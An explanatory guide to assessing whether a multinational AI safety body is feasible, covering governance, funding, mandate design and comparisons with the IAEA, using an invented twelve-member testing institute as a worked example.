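# How to assess whether a multinational AI safety body is feasible: governance, funding and cost

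## What a multinational AI safety body is, and what makes one feasible

A multinational AI safety body is an organisation that several states set up to study, test, set standards for or monitor frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, states have a loose network of national testing institutes, a UN panel of scientists and a UN forum for discussion, but no joint organisation with its own testers.

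Many people want a multinational AI safety body. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At that autumn's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But few proposals say who would join, who would decide or who would pay. A feasibility assessment is a way to answer those questions before anyone drafts a treaty.

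### Why states consider one

Harms from AI cross borders. A criminal in one country can use a model built in another to attack computers anywhere. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published, concludes that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

Very few countries and companies have the means to study those harms. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Private firms produced 91% of that year's notable models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so they depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

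Separate testing also wastes effort. If twelve governments each build the same test, they pay for it twelve times. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this part of its case for cooperation, arguing that institutes save time, staff and money by dividing up the research. Some repetition is useful because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, though few would argue for twelve copies. Cooperation also takes up the time of the small pool of officials who understand the subject.

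The argument for a multinational AI safety body draws on the economic idea of a public good, which is something everyone can use whether or not they paid for it, and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Clean air is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI. When one country works out how to make models safer and publishes the method, every country gains. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay, and together they spend too little. A shared body with compulsory contributions is one way around the problem.

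The same theory suggests that a multinational body may be unnecessary, because sometimes one actor is rich enough, and cares enough, to provide the good alone. The United States could test every frontier model at its own expense and let the world benefit. But a state acting alone chooses what to test and what to publish. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American testing institute, said that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions. That is normal for a national agency, and it is why other states might want testers who answer to them.

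### How an international organisation works

States usually begin with a founding treaty. The treaty sets the body's mandate, meaning the only tasks and powers it has. After signing, each state must ratify the treaty, which means approving it under its own constitution. The treaty usually enters into force, or becomes binding, once a set number of states have ratified it.

The member states sit on a council, which adopts the budget, appoints the head and sets policy. A quorum is the minimum number of members that must be present for a decision to count. Each member may have one vote, or the treaty may set up weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others, often in proportion to what they pay. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the work between meetings.

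Funding comes in two main forms. Members must pay assessed contributions, which they divide by an agreed formula or table called a scale of assessment. Donors may also make voluntary contributions, which they can reduce or stop and often earmark for particular uses.

Governments can set up a multinational AI safety body without a treaty, which avoids years of ratification. They can issue a joint statement and let their agencies cooperate, or they can have an existing organisation such as the UN create the body by resolution. A body created by resolution also takes on its parent organisation's budget and politics.

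### What exists in December 2026

An AI safety institute is a national government body that tests advanced models, researches their risks and writes guidance. The UK and the United States launched the first ones in November 2023. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Institutes test models with the companies' cooperation, sometimes before release. The American institute has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

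Government agencies rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access, and cannot compel full disclosure of training data or safety results, according to Chatham House, the London policy institute. The European Union is a partial exception because its AI Office also draws up codes of practice under a binding law, the AI Act.

Ten of these bodies form an international network, which governments launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts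 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed.

The network may share methods, coordinate research and develop tests together. Its founding document is a statement of intent, so the network cannot bind its members or any company. Its main product so far is guidance for outside testers, which the members completed in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make two tests comparable and how to get the best performance from a model.

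The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Their terms end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington.

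The Panel may publish one summary report a year and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It may only synthesise existing research, must not cover military uses of AI, and does not set rules or prescribe policy. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The secretariat does not direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

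The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy and hear the Panel's report. It has no power to regulate or enforce. The opening session was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The two chairs wrote a summary of the session. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

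### Six tests of feasibility

A multinational AI safety body is feasible if it could be made to work. "Work" covers several largely unrelated things, which are easier to consider one at a time.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Need | Would the body do something useful that no existing body does, or could do with small changes? |
| Participation | Would the states whose money, companies or consent the work depends on join, and stay? |
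| Decision-making | Could the members reach decisions clear enough and fast enough for the task? |
| Capability | Could the body get the people, the computing power and the access to models that its mandate requires? |
| Money | Would reliable income cover the costs? |
| Durability | Would the body go on working after a change of government, the loss of a member or a turn in the technology? |

Doing well on one feasibility test does not make up for failing another. For example, a well-funded institute that no developer will work with has no unreleased models to test. Existing bodies' results can differ widely from one feasibility test to another.

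The United Nations says the Panel is needed because it fills a gap that no existing body addresses. But the UN created the Panel, and Tanner and colleagues report that people at a July 2026 policy meeting saw much the same list of issues in a separate international safety report. Independent assessment of frontier models is still needed, because most governments cannot do it themselves. The Panel could not meet that need by testing models, because it may only review other people's research. It also says that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. This limited access is a handicap for a review panel, but it would make a body with a mandate to test models fail on capability.

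The Assembly voted to appoint the Panel's 40 members over an American objection, which shows that decisions can be made without full participation. The US representative, quoted in the Inquirer, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" and cited the risk of influence by authoritarian regimes. Two American scientists sit on the Panel as individuals, but their membership is no substitute for the backing of the US government, since the United States hosts most of the industry.

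By contrast, nearly everyone joined the Dialogue, but the text was weakened to achieve this. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the process was meant to end in a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. By July, negotiators had reduced this to a declaration. In the final version, the chairs of the second session will only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". That may be good enough for a discussion forum, but an institute that had to agree on a pass mark for a dangerous model could not work this way.

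The American institute is well placed on capability, with agreements covering five major developers, but its position at home is less secure. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on early government access to frontier models gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and a consultative role to NIST. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new access scheme would connect with the institute's testing. An organisation can therefore have skills and access but still fall short on durability.

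Funding is the Panel's weak point. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support its members "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions for the rest. The Panel produced its first report within about three months of its first meeting, but it could not have done so without the four donors the report thanks. These are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, and any of them could stop paying.

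The small network has so far been more durable than the Dialogue. All ten founding members were still in it in July 2026, after a change of administration in Washington. It has survived partly because membership requires little, and because it changed its name and focus when priorities changed. The Dialogue has sixteen times as many participating countries, but its mandate is settled for only one more session, after which the General Assembly may or may not renew it.

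### Feasible, desirable, likely

People who argue about proposed AI bodies often confuse three claims. A body is feasible if some realistic combination of members, rules, staff and income would pass all six tests. It is desirable if it would do more good than the same money and diplomatic effort would do elsewhere. It is likely if governments will create it by some stated date.

A global inspectorate with access to every leading laboratory, though it might be very desirable, is not feasible at present because the United States and China would not join. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models. A testing institute run by other countries would not need either of them to join. It would still have a milder participation problem, because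 many of those countries worry about losing access to American or Chinese technology and so have grown less keen on strict rules.

Governments can also create a body that has little to do. Some participants in the July meeting thought this was true of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-led project whose founding agreement 29 countries had just signed.

Likelihood changes fastest of the three. Guterres, who made the November appeal, leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and his successor may care less. But likelihood could also rise. Chatham House expects that lasting governance of AI may come only in response to a crisis, and a crisis could make a new body likely within weeks. Training testers and negotiating access with companies would take longer, which is a good reason to assess feasibility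 beforehand.

### The example institute

Every calculation in the assessment uses the same invented institute, which has 12 member states. All are middle powers, meaning countries with sizeable economies but without an AI industry on the scale of America's or China's. The institute employs 150 people, and its mandate is to test advanced AI models before and after release. It has no inspection powers, so it cannot enter a company's premises or demand its files.

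The members differ in size, and the differences matter for both votes and money.

| Members (illustration) | Share of combined national income, each | Share, together |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member | 25% | 25% |
| Next three | 15% | 45% |
| Other eight | 3.75% | 30% |

Suppose every member had one vote. The eight smallest would hold two thirds of the votes with 30% of the income, and could outvote the four countries with the other 70%. If votes were proportional to income instead, the four largest could decide everything by simple majority without consulting the rest.

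The lack of inspection powers limits the institute's work more before a model's release than after it. After release, the institute can download any model whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and it can pay to use closed models. Before release, it can test only what a developer agrees to show it, and nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, outside its members' territory.

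## Define the mandate and check whether a new body is needed

In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call for stronger controls on frontier AI. They also suggested looking into a new international body that would write standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model's capabilities pass a threshold (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*). The wording is too vague for anyone to assess yet whether such a body is feasible. Verification means checks by outsiders that a state or company is keeping a commitment. To "enable" it might mean publishing a method for checking a model, auditing a country's regulator or sending inspectors into a data centre. Anyone can publish a method, but an audit needs a government's consent, and an inspection needs a right of entry, which is much harder to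 negotiate.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and found that most left out the specific features a body would need to work. An assessor can fix this by rewriting the proposal as a list of functions, each a single task with an output that somebody can receive, such as a test report or a certificate. Beside each function, the assessor notes what power it needs over states or firms and who, if anyone, already performs it.

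### From models to functions

Maas and Villalobos sorted the proposals into seven models, each with precedents in other fields. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had described four. The two lists largely overlap.

| Seven models | A common precedent | Closest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
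| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | The G7, the G20 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
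| Stabilisation and emergency response | The Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | The particle physics laboratory CERN | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Institutional models are useful for finding precedents, but they are a poor basis for a mandate because each combines several functions. For example, the Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, but states might welcome the help and refuse the monitoring.

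Ho and colleagues therefore also listed eight separate functions, and in 2023 they could name existing international efforts on only three of them. Governments have since created the national institutes, their network and the UN Panel, and the OECD has absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, one of the providers on the 2023 list. The updated table below adds political agreement and emergency alerts, and lists testing separately.

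| Function | Output | Power needed | Main providers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Published methods and tools | Firms' consent, for work on closed models | Developers, universities, national institutes |
| Testing | A report on a named model | Before release, the developer's consent or a law; little afterwards | National institutes |
| Scientific assessment | A regular summary of the evidence | None | The UN Panel |
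| Political agreement | A declaration or set of principles | Each state's consent to be bound | The UN Dialogue, G7, G20, OECD |
| Setting standards | A written standard | None to publish it; national law to make it binding | The standards bodies ISO and IEC; the EU |
| Help with applying standards | Advice, training, model laws | The state's invitation | UNESCO, in part |
| Checking compliance | An audit or certificate | The state's consent, or a right of entry to firms | The EU, for its own market; no worldwide body |
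| Controlling inputs | Export licences for chips and chip-making machines | National export law | Exporting states, including the US, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Building frontier models | A trained model | None, but a great deal of money and computing power | Private companies |
| Widening access | Cheap or free use, with training | Contracts with developers | Developers that publish weights; UN capacity-building work |
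| Emergency alerts | A warning and a joint response | A duty on states or firms to report | The OECD, which tracks reported incidents |

Testing and checking compliance can involve the same test, but they differ in what happens after a bad result. A developer may be willing to cooperate if the result only informs governments. If it can keep a model off the market, the developer and its home government will want a say in the method, the choice of testers and the appeals process. A mandate that doesn't specify the consequences of a bad result leaves the hardest negotiation for later.

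### The gap test

The gap test takes the list of functions and removes those that do not justify a new body. It has four steps.

1. List the functions, each with its output and the power it needs.
2. Write down who performs each one now, for which countries, and how well.
3. Where nobody performs a function well enough, find out why. The usual causes are money, mandate, access and will.
4. Strike out every gap that would still be there after the new body opened.

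Most of the work is in the third step, since each cause has a different remedy.

Some providers are authorized to do a job but cannot afford it. The UN's Global Dialogue, for example, received no new regular budget and depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing offices (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Donors could cover such a shortfall without creating a new body. A new body is the better solution only if it can require members to pay, or if it lets several states share a cost that none would bear alone.

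More money will not help where the mandate is the problem. The UN Panel may only review existing research, so a larger budget could improve its reviews but would not allow it to run tests. Many other initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Before proposing a new organisation, it is worth asking the existing one's members whether they would widen its mandate. Many of the same governments would have to approve the new body, and if they object to the function itself, they will object to the new body too.

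Access is harder because the body would need resources that others own. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) observed in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that a few private companies, largely American, hold most of the safety expertise and computing power. Founding a body does not oblige those companies to share. Ho and colleagues expected developers to hesitate, since outsiders with access might copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. They also noted that the risk depends on the work. Testers can do many evaluations through the same online interface that customers use. Research into a model's internal workings requires the weights, but it may not require the newest model.

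The last reason a function may go unperformed is a lack of political will. Sometimes states could perform or allow it but prefer not to, and a new body would face the same reluctance. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that only a crisis would overcome it. If so, drafters can prepare such a function for later, but should not count it as a reason to open the body now.

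Here is the test applied to functions that the example institute's founders might consider.

| Function (illustration) | Main cause of the gap | Would the institute close it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | Money: small states cannot each afford a full team | Yes, by pooling | Keep |
| Testing unreleased models | Access | Only where developers agree | Keep, on that condition |
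| Publishing test methods | Little gap: the network of institutes does this | It would add to existing work | Keep as a by-product |
| Checking companies' compliance | Will: states have not granted a right of entry | No | Drop |
| Controlling chip exports | Will: exporting states prefer their own controls | No | Drop |

The second function, early testing, is probably the one members would value most, but their treaty cannot deliver it. The institute can offer developers one set of tests that 12 governments accept, in place of up to 12 sets. Its founders should find out whether that is enough to get developers to cooperate before they promise early testing to their parliaments.

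### Checking compliance without inspecting firms

A body without inspections can still check compliance in some ways. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies.

The organisation would first agree minimum standards with national regulators. It would then audit each country to check whether its laws contain the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them, and would certify the countries that passed. The organisation would not need the power to impose penalties, because participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

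Aviation already works much like this. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The US aviation regulator separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from US routes if the country falls short, which gives countries a reason to comply.

Trager and colleagues suggested going further and making the trade bans a condition of certification, so a state that failed to enforce them would lose its own certificate. This would make enforcement the default. Usually, punishing a rule-breaker takes political effort, and every state hopes another will make it. Countries too small to run a regulator could invite the organisation to monitor their firms.

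Certification appeals to countries with leading developers because commercial secrets stay with the home regulator. But the scheme assumes that those countries regulate their developers and agree on minimum standards. Outside the EU, government testers still rely mostly on voluntary access, so an auditor would find little to certify in the United States today. Customs officers cannot stop software as they stop goods. The proposal also warns that if one large market left, others might follow. Twelve middle powers could certify one another, but their import rules would influence foreign developers only if their combined market were too valuable to lose. Certification therefore does not belong in the example institute's first mandate.

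### The case against a new body

Critics of new bodies say there are too many already. Camelli and de Mooij report that 2,220 AI governance initiatives existed in November 2025, while 118 countries remained outside the international ones. Those who complain about fragmentation propose different remedies. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to draw the efforts into one negotiated roadmap. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with many Chinese contributors, recommends a system centred on the UN. Komaitis would leave the work distributed and connect it better.

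The number of AI safety initiatives is a poor guide to whether any one function is covered. For example, the network of institutes that test models has ten members, and most governments have no testing institute of their own. A new body that only tested models would overlap with existing initiatives much less than one that also held summits and issued principles.

Komaitis bases his case on the history of the internet. In 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network, and the response was chaotic. Countries and companies then built their own incident teams. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began linking them, but no central authority took over. Komaitis concludes that governments should build expertise close to where problems occur and connect it through common standards.

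It is a good argument for local expertise, but the analogy is weaker on access. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. Incident teams could examine the networks they looked after, but a foreign company can keep its model from a national AI institute, and a small country has little to bargain with for access. Komaitis also doesn't think every country needs a laboratory for frontier models. He allows for regional evaluation centres, and the example institute could be one of them.

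A more serious objection is that new bodies take a long time to set up. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It gained stronger verification powers in 1997. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international assessments. Maas and Villalobos add that states have increasingly preferred to extend existing institutions, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements.

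Much of the IAEA's delay concerned powers over states, which the example institute does not seek. Governments can also start a body without a treaty, as they did with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections. But optimism about speed has a poor record in AI. In 2023 Trager and colleagues recommended that states agree the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, and the organisation still does not exist.

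The third difficulty is the shortage of experts. Ho and colleagues worried that an international project would pull safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models, where they may do more good. They suggested joint appointments as a partial remedy. One shared team of 150 could use scarce experts better than 12 national teams, but only if members don't also build full teams of their own. If they do, the new body will make the shortage worse. At this stage, founders should ask each government whether it plans to build a national team.

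### Five options for the example institute

After the gap test, the example institute's remaining functions are testing and publishing methods. Its founders have five options for these functions, including doing nothing.

Making no change is reasonable if other countries' institutes publish enough and the 12 governments trust them. It costs nothing extra and takes no experts from anyone, but the governments would still have no say in what those institutes test or publish.

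A stronger network would keep the work in national institutes and make their results comparable. Komaitis's version includes common evaluation standards, secure channels for sensitive information, accreditation for institutes that can handle frontier systems, and agreed routes to model access. Its main advantage is that the network already exists and needs no treaty. National teams also notice local problems, such as Komaitis's example of a researcher in Nairobi who identifies language risks that a Silicon Valley evaluator misses. This option suits members that already have capable institutes. Members without one would still have to build it, and a statement of intent cannot oblige anyone to pay.

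A unit inside an existing organisation could start quickly because the host already has a payroll, a legal identity and a building. But the choice of host determines who else gets a say. Hausenloy and Dennis advised the UN to focus on norms and consensus because it has little capacity for technical oversight. According to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), the G20 includes most of the important governments, and the UK could use its presidency to promote global guardrails, but it would need support from the United States and China. For a testing unit, a technical organisation with few members hostile to the work would be a better host than the UN or the G20.

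A new treaty body takes longer to set up, so members should want something specific in return. For example, it can have compulsory contributions, its own voting rules and a head whom no host organisation can overrule. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, so there may be support for such a body. The treaty is worth the wait if members expect to need the institute for decades and do not trust voluntary funding to last.

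The most ambitious option is to build models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers this option for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The memo compares four ways for them to obtain advanced AI. A country that buys closed models could be cut off from them. Free models with published weights lag behind the frontier, and governments may one day stop their release. National champions are expensive and duplicate one another's work. The memo concludes that only the fourth option, a partnership, offers near-frontier models and independence at a bearable cost.

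They projected that the cost of the largest training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They cautioned that the method behind such figures has significant limitations. As an illustration, if the example institute's members bought that 2028 cluster and split the price according to national income, the largest would pay about $5.2 billion and each of the eight smallest about $0.8 billion. Members would also have to pay for electricity, staff and the next cluster.

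The memo's case on talent is weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that total includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work in American laboratories. The partnership could recruit them only if they were willing to leave. It would also depend on American chips at first.

Joint development would suit governments whose main fear is losing access to advanced AI. It would also give them at least one frontier model they could examine without asking a company. But it would not replace independent testing, because an organisation that had spent billions on a model would be a poor judge of whether to release it. The example institute's purpose is testing, so its realistic options are a hosted unit and a treaty body. The treaty body is the better choice only if compulsory income and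 control by the 12 members are worth the delay.

### Warning signs in a draft mandate

A mandate to both promote and police AI causes problems if it does not say which duty prevails. The two duties will eventually conflict, for instance when further tests would delay a medical system that poorer members are waiting for. The IAEA has such a double mandate, and proposals modelled on the agency often include one too. Some other combinations are harmless. Ho and colleagues thought scientific assessment and safety research were an obvious pair, since each informs the other.

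A mandate to "promote", "foster" or "support" AI safety commits the body to no output that anyone could check. A mandate to "ensure" safety commits it to too much, because a body without access to unreleased models cannot ensure that they are safe. A scope of "artificial intelligence" is too wide for a staff of 150, because billions of people use the technology for ordinary purposes.

Numbers can also become outdated. Trager and colleagues gave the example of a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 calculations, and noted that the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. A figure like that belongs in an annex that the council can amend, because changing the treaty itself would require another round of ratification. Finally, if a draft never mentions existing providers, its drafters probably skipped the gap test. The draft should state whose work the body will use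 and whose it will take over.

The example institute's mandate could be short. The institute tests advanced general-purpose models for serious risks, before release if the developer agrees and after release whether or not it agrees. It reports to its members and publishes its methods and results, except where they would help an attacker. It does not build, promote or license AI, and only its council can add a function.

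## Choose comparators and test how far they apply

A comparator is an existing or past organisation that an assessor uses as evidence about how a proposed one would work. The usual comparator for an AI body is the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) traces the idea of an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023, when several academics, companies and states, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General proposed it. The idea is still popular. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Robinson's 2025 plan for a UN-convened agency that would start by 2028, after talks between the United States and China.

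People who want an "IAEA for AI" may want quite different things, some an inspectorate and others an advice service, because the IAEA does several jobs with very different powers. Its inspectors may enter nuclear sites to account for material. On reactor safety, it only publishes standards, sends review missions and gives advice, and governments stay in charge.

### How to pick them

Comparators are best chosen by function. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of case studies by outside experts, concluded that which functions carry over matters more than which institution most resembles AI governance. Julia Morse, author of its chapter on institutional design, would start from the problem states need to solve. In her view, if they disagree about whether AI is dangerous, they need something like the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. If they agree on the danger but expect some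 countries to ignore the rules, they need standards that somebody else can enforce, as in aviation.

The next comparison is between the things each body has to control or examine. Inspectors can weigh uranium and nobody can copy it, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy in full.

The number and type of actors also affect how far a comparator applies. Governments ran almost the whole nuclear industry in the 1950s, so an agreement among governments covered nearly everyone. Private companies build frontier AI models, but Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of them. The assessor should also ask who backed the comparator. Morse links the success of the IAEA and the aviation body ICAO directly to support from countries like the United States. Twelve middle powers would not have that support, so they should give less weight to the record of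 both.

An AI safety body needs more trust among its members when its work involves secret information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A body that tests unreleased models would face the same difficulty, but a panel that reads published papers would not.

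States accept nuclear inspections partly because they get help with civilian nuclear technology in return. A proposed AI body that offers its members no comparable benefit cannot expect similar membership.

A feasibility study needs more than one comparator, and three to five is a reasonable number. Hatz reports that historians of nuclear policy warn that they have a sample of one, because nuclear weapons arrived only once and nobody can observe how else events might have gone. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is a convenient source of candidates, but its author warns that much of it comes from conversations with language models, so each entry needs checking.

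At least one comparator should be a failure, because looking only at bodies that survived makes success seem more likely than it is. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN in 1946, is a good one for AI. It would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for atomic bombs and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The organisation for the nuclear test-ban treaty failed in a different way. The treaty's negotiators required every state on a list to join before it took effect. Some never did, so the organisation still cannot carry out on-site inspections.

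Before studying each comparator closely, the assessor should write down what would make it a poor comparison. For CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the assessor might write that the comparison is useful only if the new body controls the equipment it needs. Recording this at the start makes it harder to explain away a mismatch later.

### The IAEA's founding bargain

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Under his plan, advanced nuclear countries would hand over some of their nuclear material, and the agency would pass it on for medicine, farming, research and electricity. This would reduce the stocks available for bombs and might persuade other countries that they did not need their own. The United States and the Soviet Union held secret talks, a small group of states drafted the statute, and the agency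 opened in 1957.

The statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Countries without nuclear technology accepted the controls because they got help in return. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter in the Microsoft volume, thinks such a bargain can decide whether a new regime succeeds or fails.

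Eisenhower planned the IAEA mainly as a clearing house for nuclear material, but it never took on that role. The United States and then the Soviet Union began to supply their partners directly, and more countries started their own programmes, so nobody needed a clearing house. The agency became important for its inspections instead. The IAEA is therefore weak evidence that a body can be designed in advance.

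The example institute can offer developers less in return. It can spare them some repeated testing, but it has no technology or material to give them.

### How safeguards grew

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. They were voluntary at first, and the agency checked that buyers were not misusing nuclear material because the countries that supplied it wanted that assurance. According to Belfield, the earliest rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

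The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, covering all of the country's nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers had no such obligation.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light in 1991. The agency then negotiated the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Countries may refuse it, and Findlay lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among those that had not concluded one. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols.

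The inspection powers that people have in mind when they propose an "IAEA for AI" came after the agency was founded, from a separate treaty and a scandal. Belfield takes encouragement from the same history, concluding that a body can start small and add powers as trust grows. That is a fair conclusion, and it supports the example institute's narrow first mandate. But it would be a mistake to promise parliaments that inspection powers will follow, because the NPT helped the IAEA gain those powers and no AI treaty yet provides similar help.

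### How an inspection works

A country first declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where. Inspectors visit the sites and check the material against the declaration. They seal containers so that they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened them, and they take samples for laboratories to analyse. Cameras monitor the sites between visits. Analysts at headquarters study satellite images, published information and, in extreme circumstances, intelligence from member states.

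The IAEA can set a precise target because it can measure nuclear material. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect within a month the diversion of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb.

If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's head reports this to the Board of Governors. The Board can declare a violation and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Board has referred Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

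The IAEA does all this with relatively few inspectors. Findlay put the number at roughly 200 in 2024, out of a staff of about 2,560. That year they carried out more than 3,000 field verifications, and the system covered over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This is an average of little more than two verifications per location, so the agency relies heavily on equipment. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

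For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared material, according to an IAEA statement reprinted by Energy Jobline (2025). In the five recognised nuclear powers, the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. If the United States and China ever accepted AI inspections, they would probably want similar terms and offer only a few data centres of their own choosing.

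Inspectors also depend on being given access. The IAEA (2026) stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict, and by June it had carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. In September its head said that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). The agency had warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material, according to a later IAEA report (2026). A testing institute could follow this practice at no cost by publishing the fact that it could not test a model when the developer refuses access.

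### Who sits on the Board

All members meet once a year in a general conference, but the 35-member Board holds most of the power. It approves safeguards agreements, safety standards and the work programme, and decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The five recognised nuclear powers and the countries with the most advanced nuclear industries in each region have seats that are permanent in practice. Other members take two-year turns by region, and no member has a veto.

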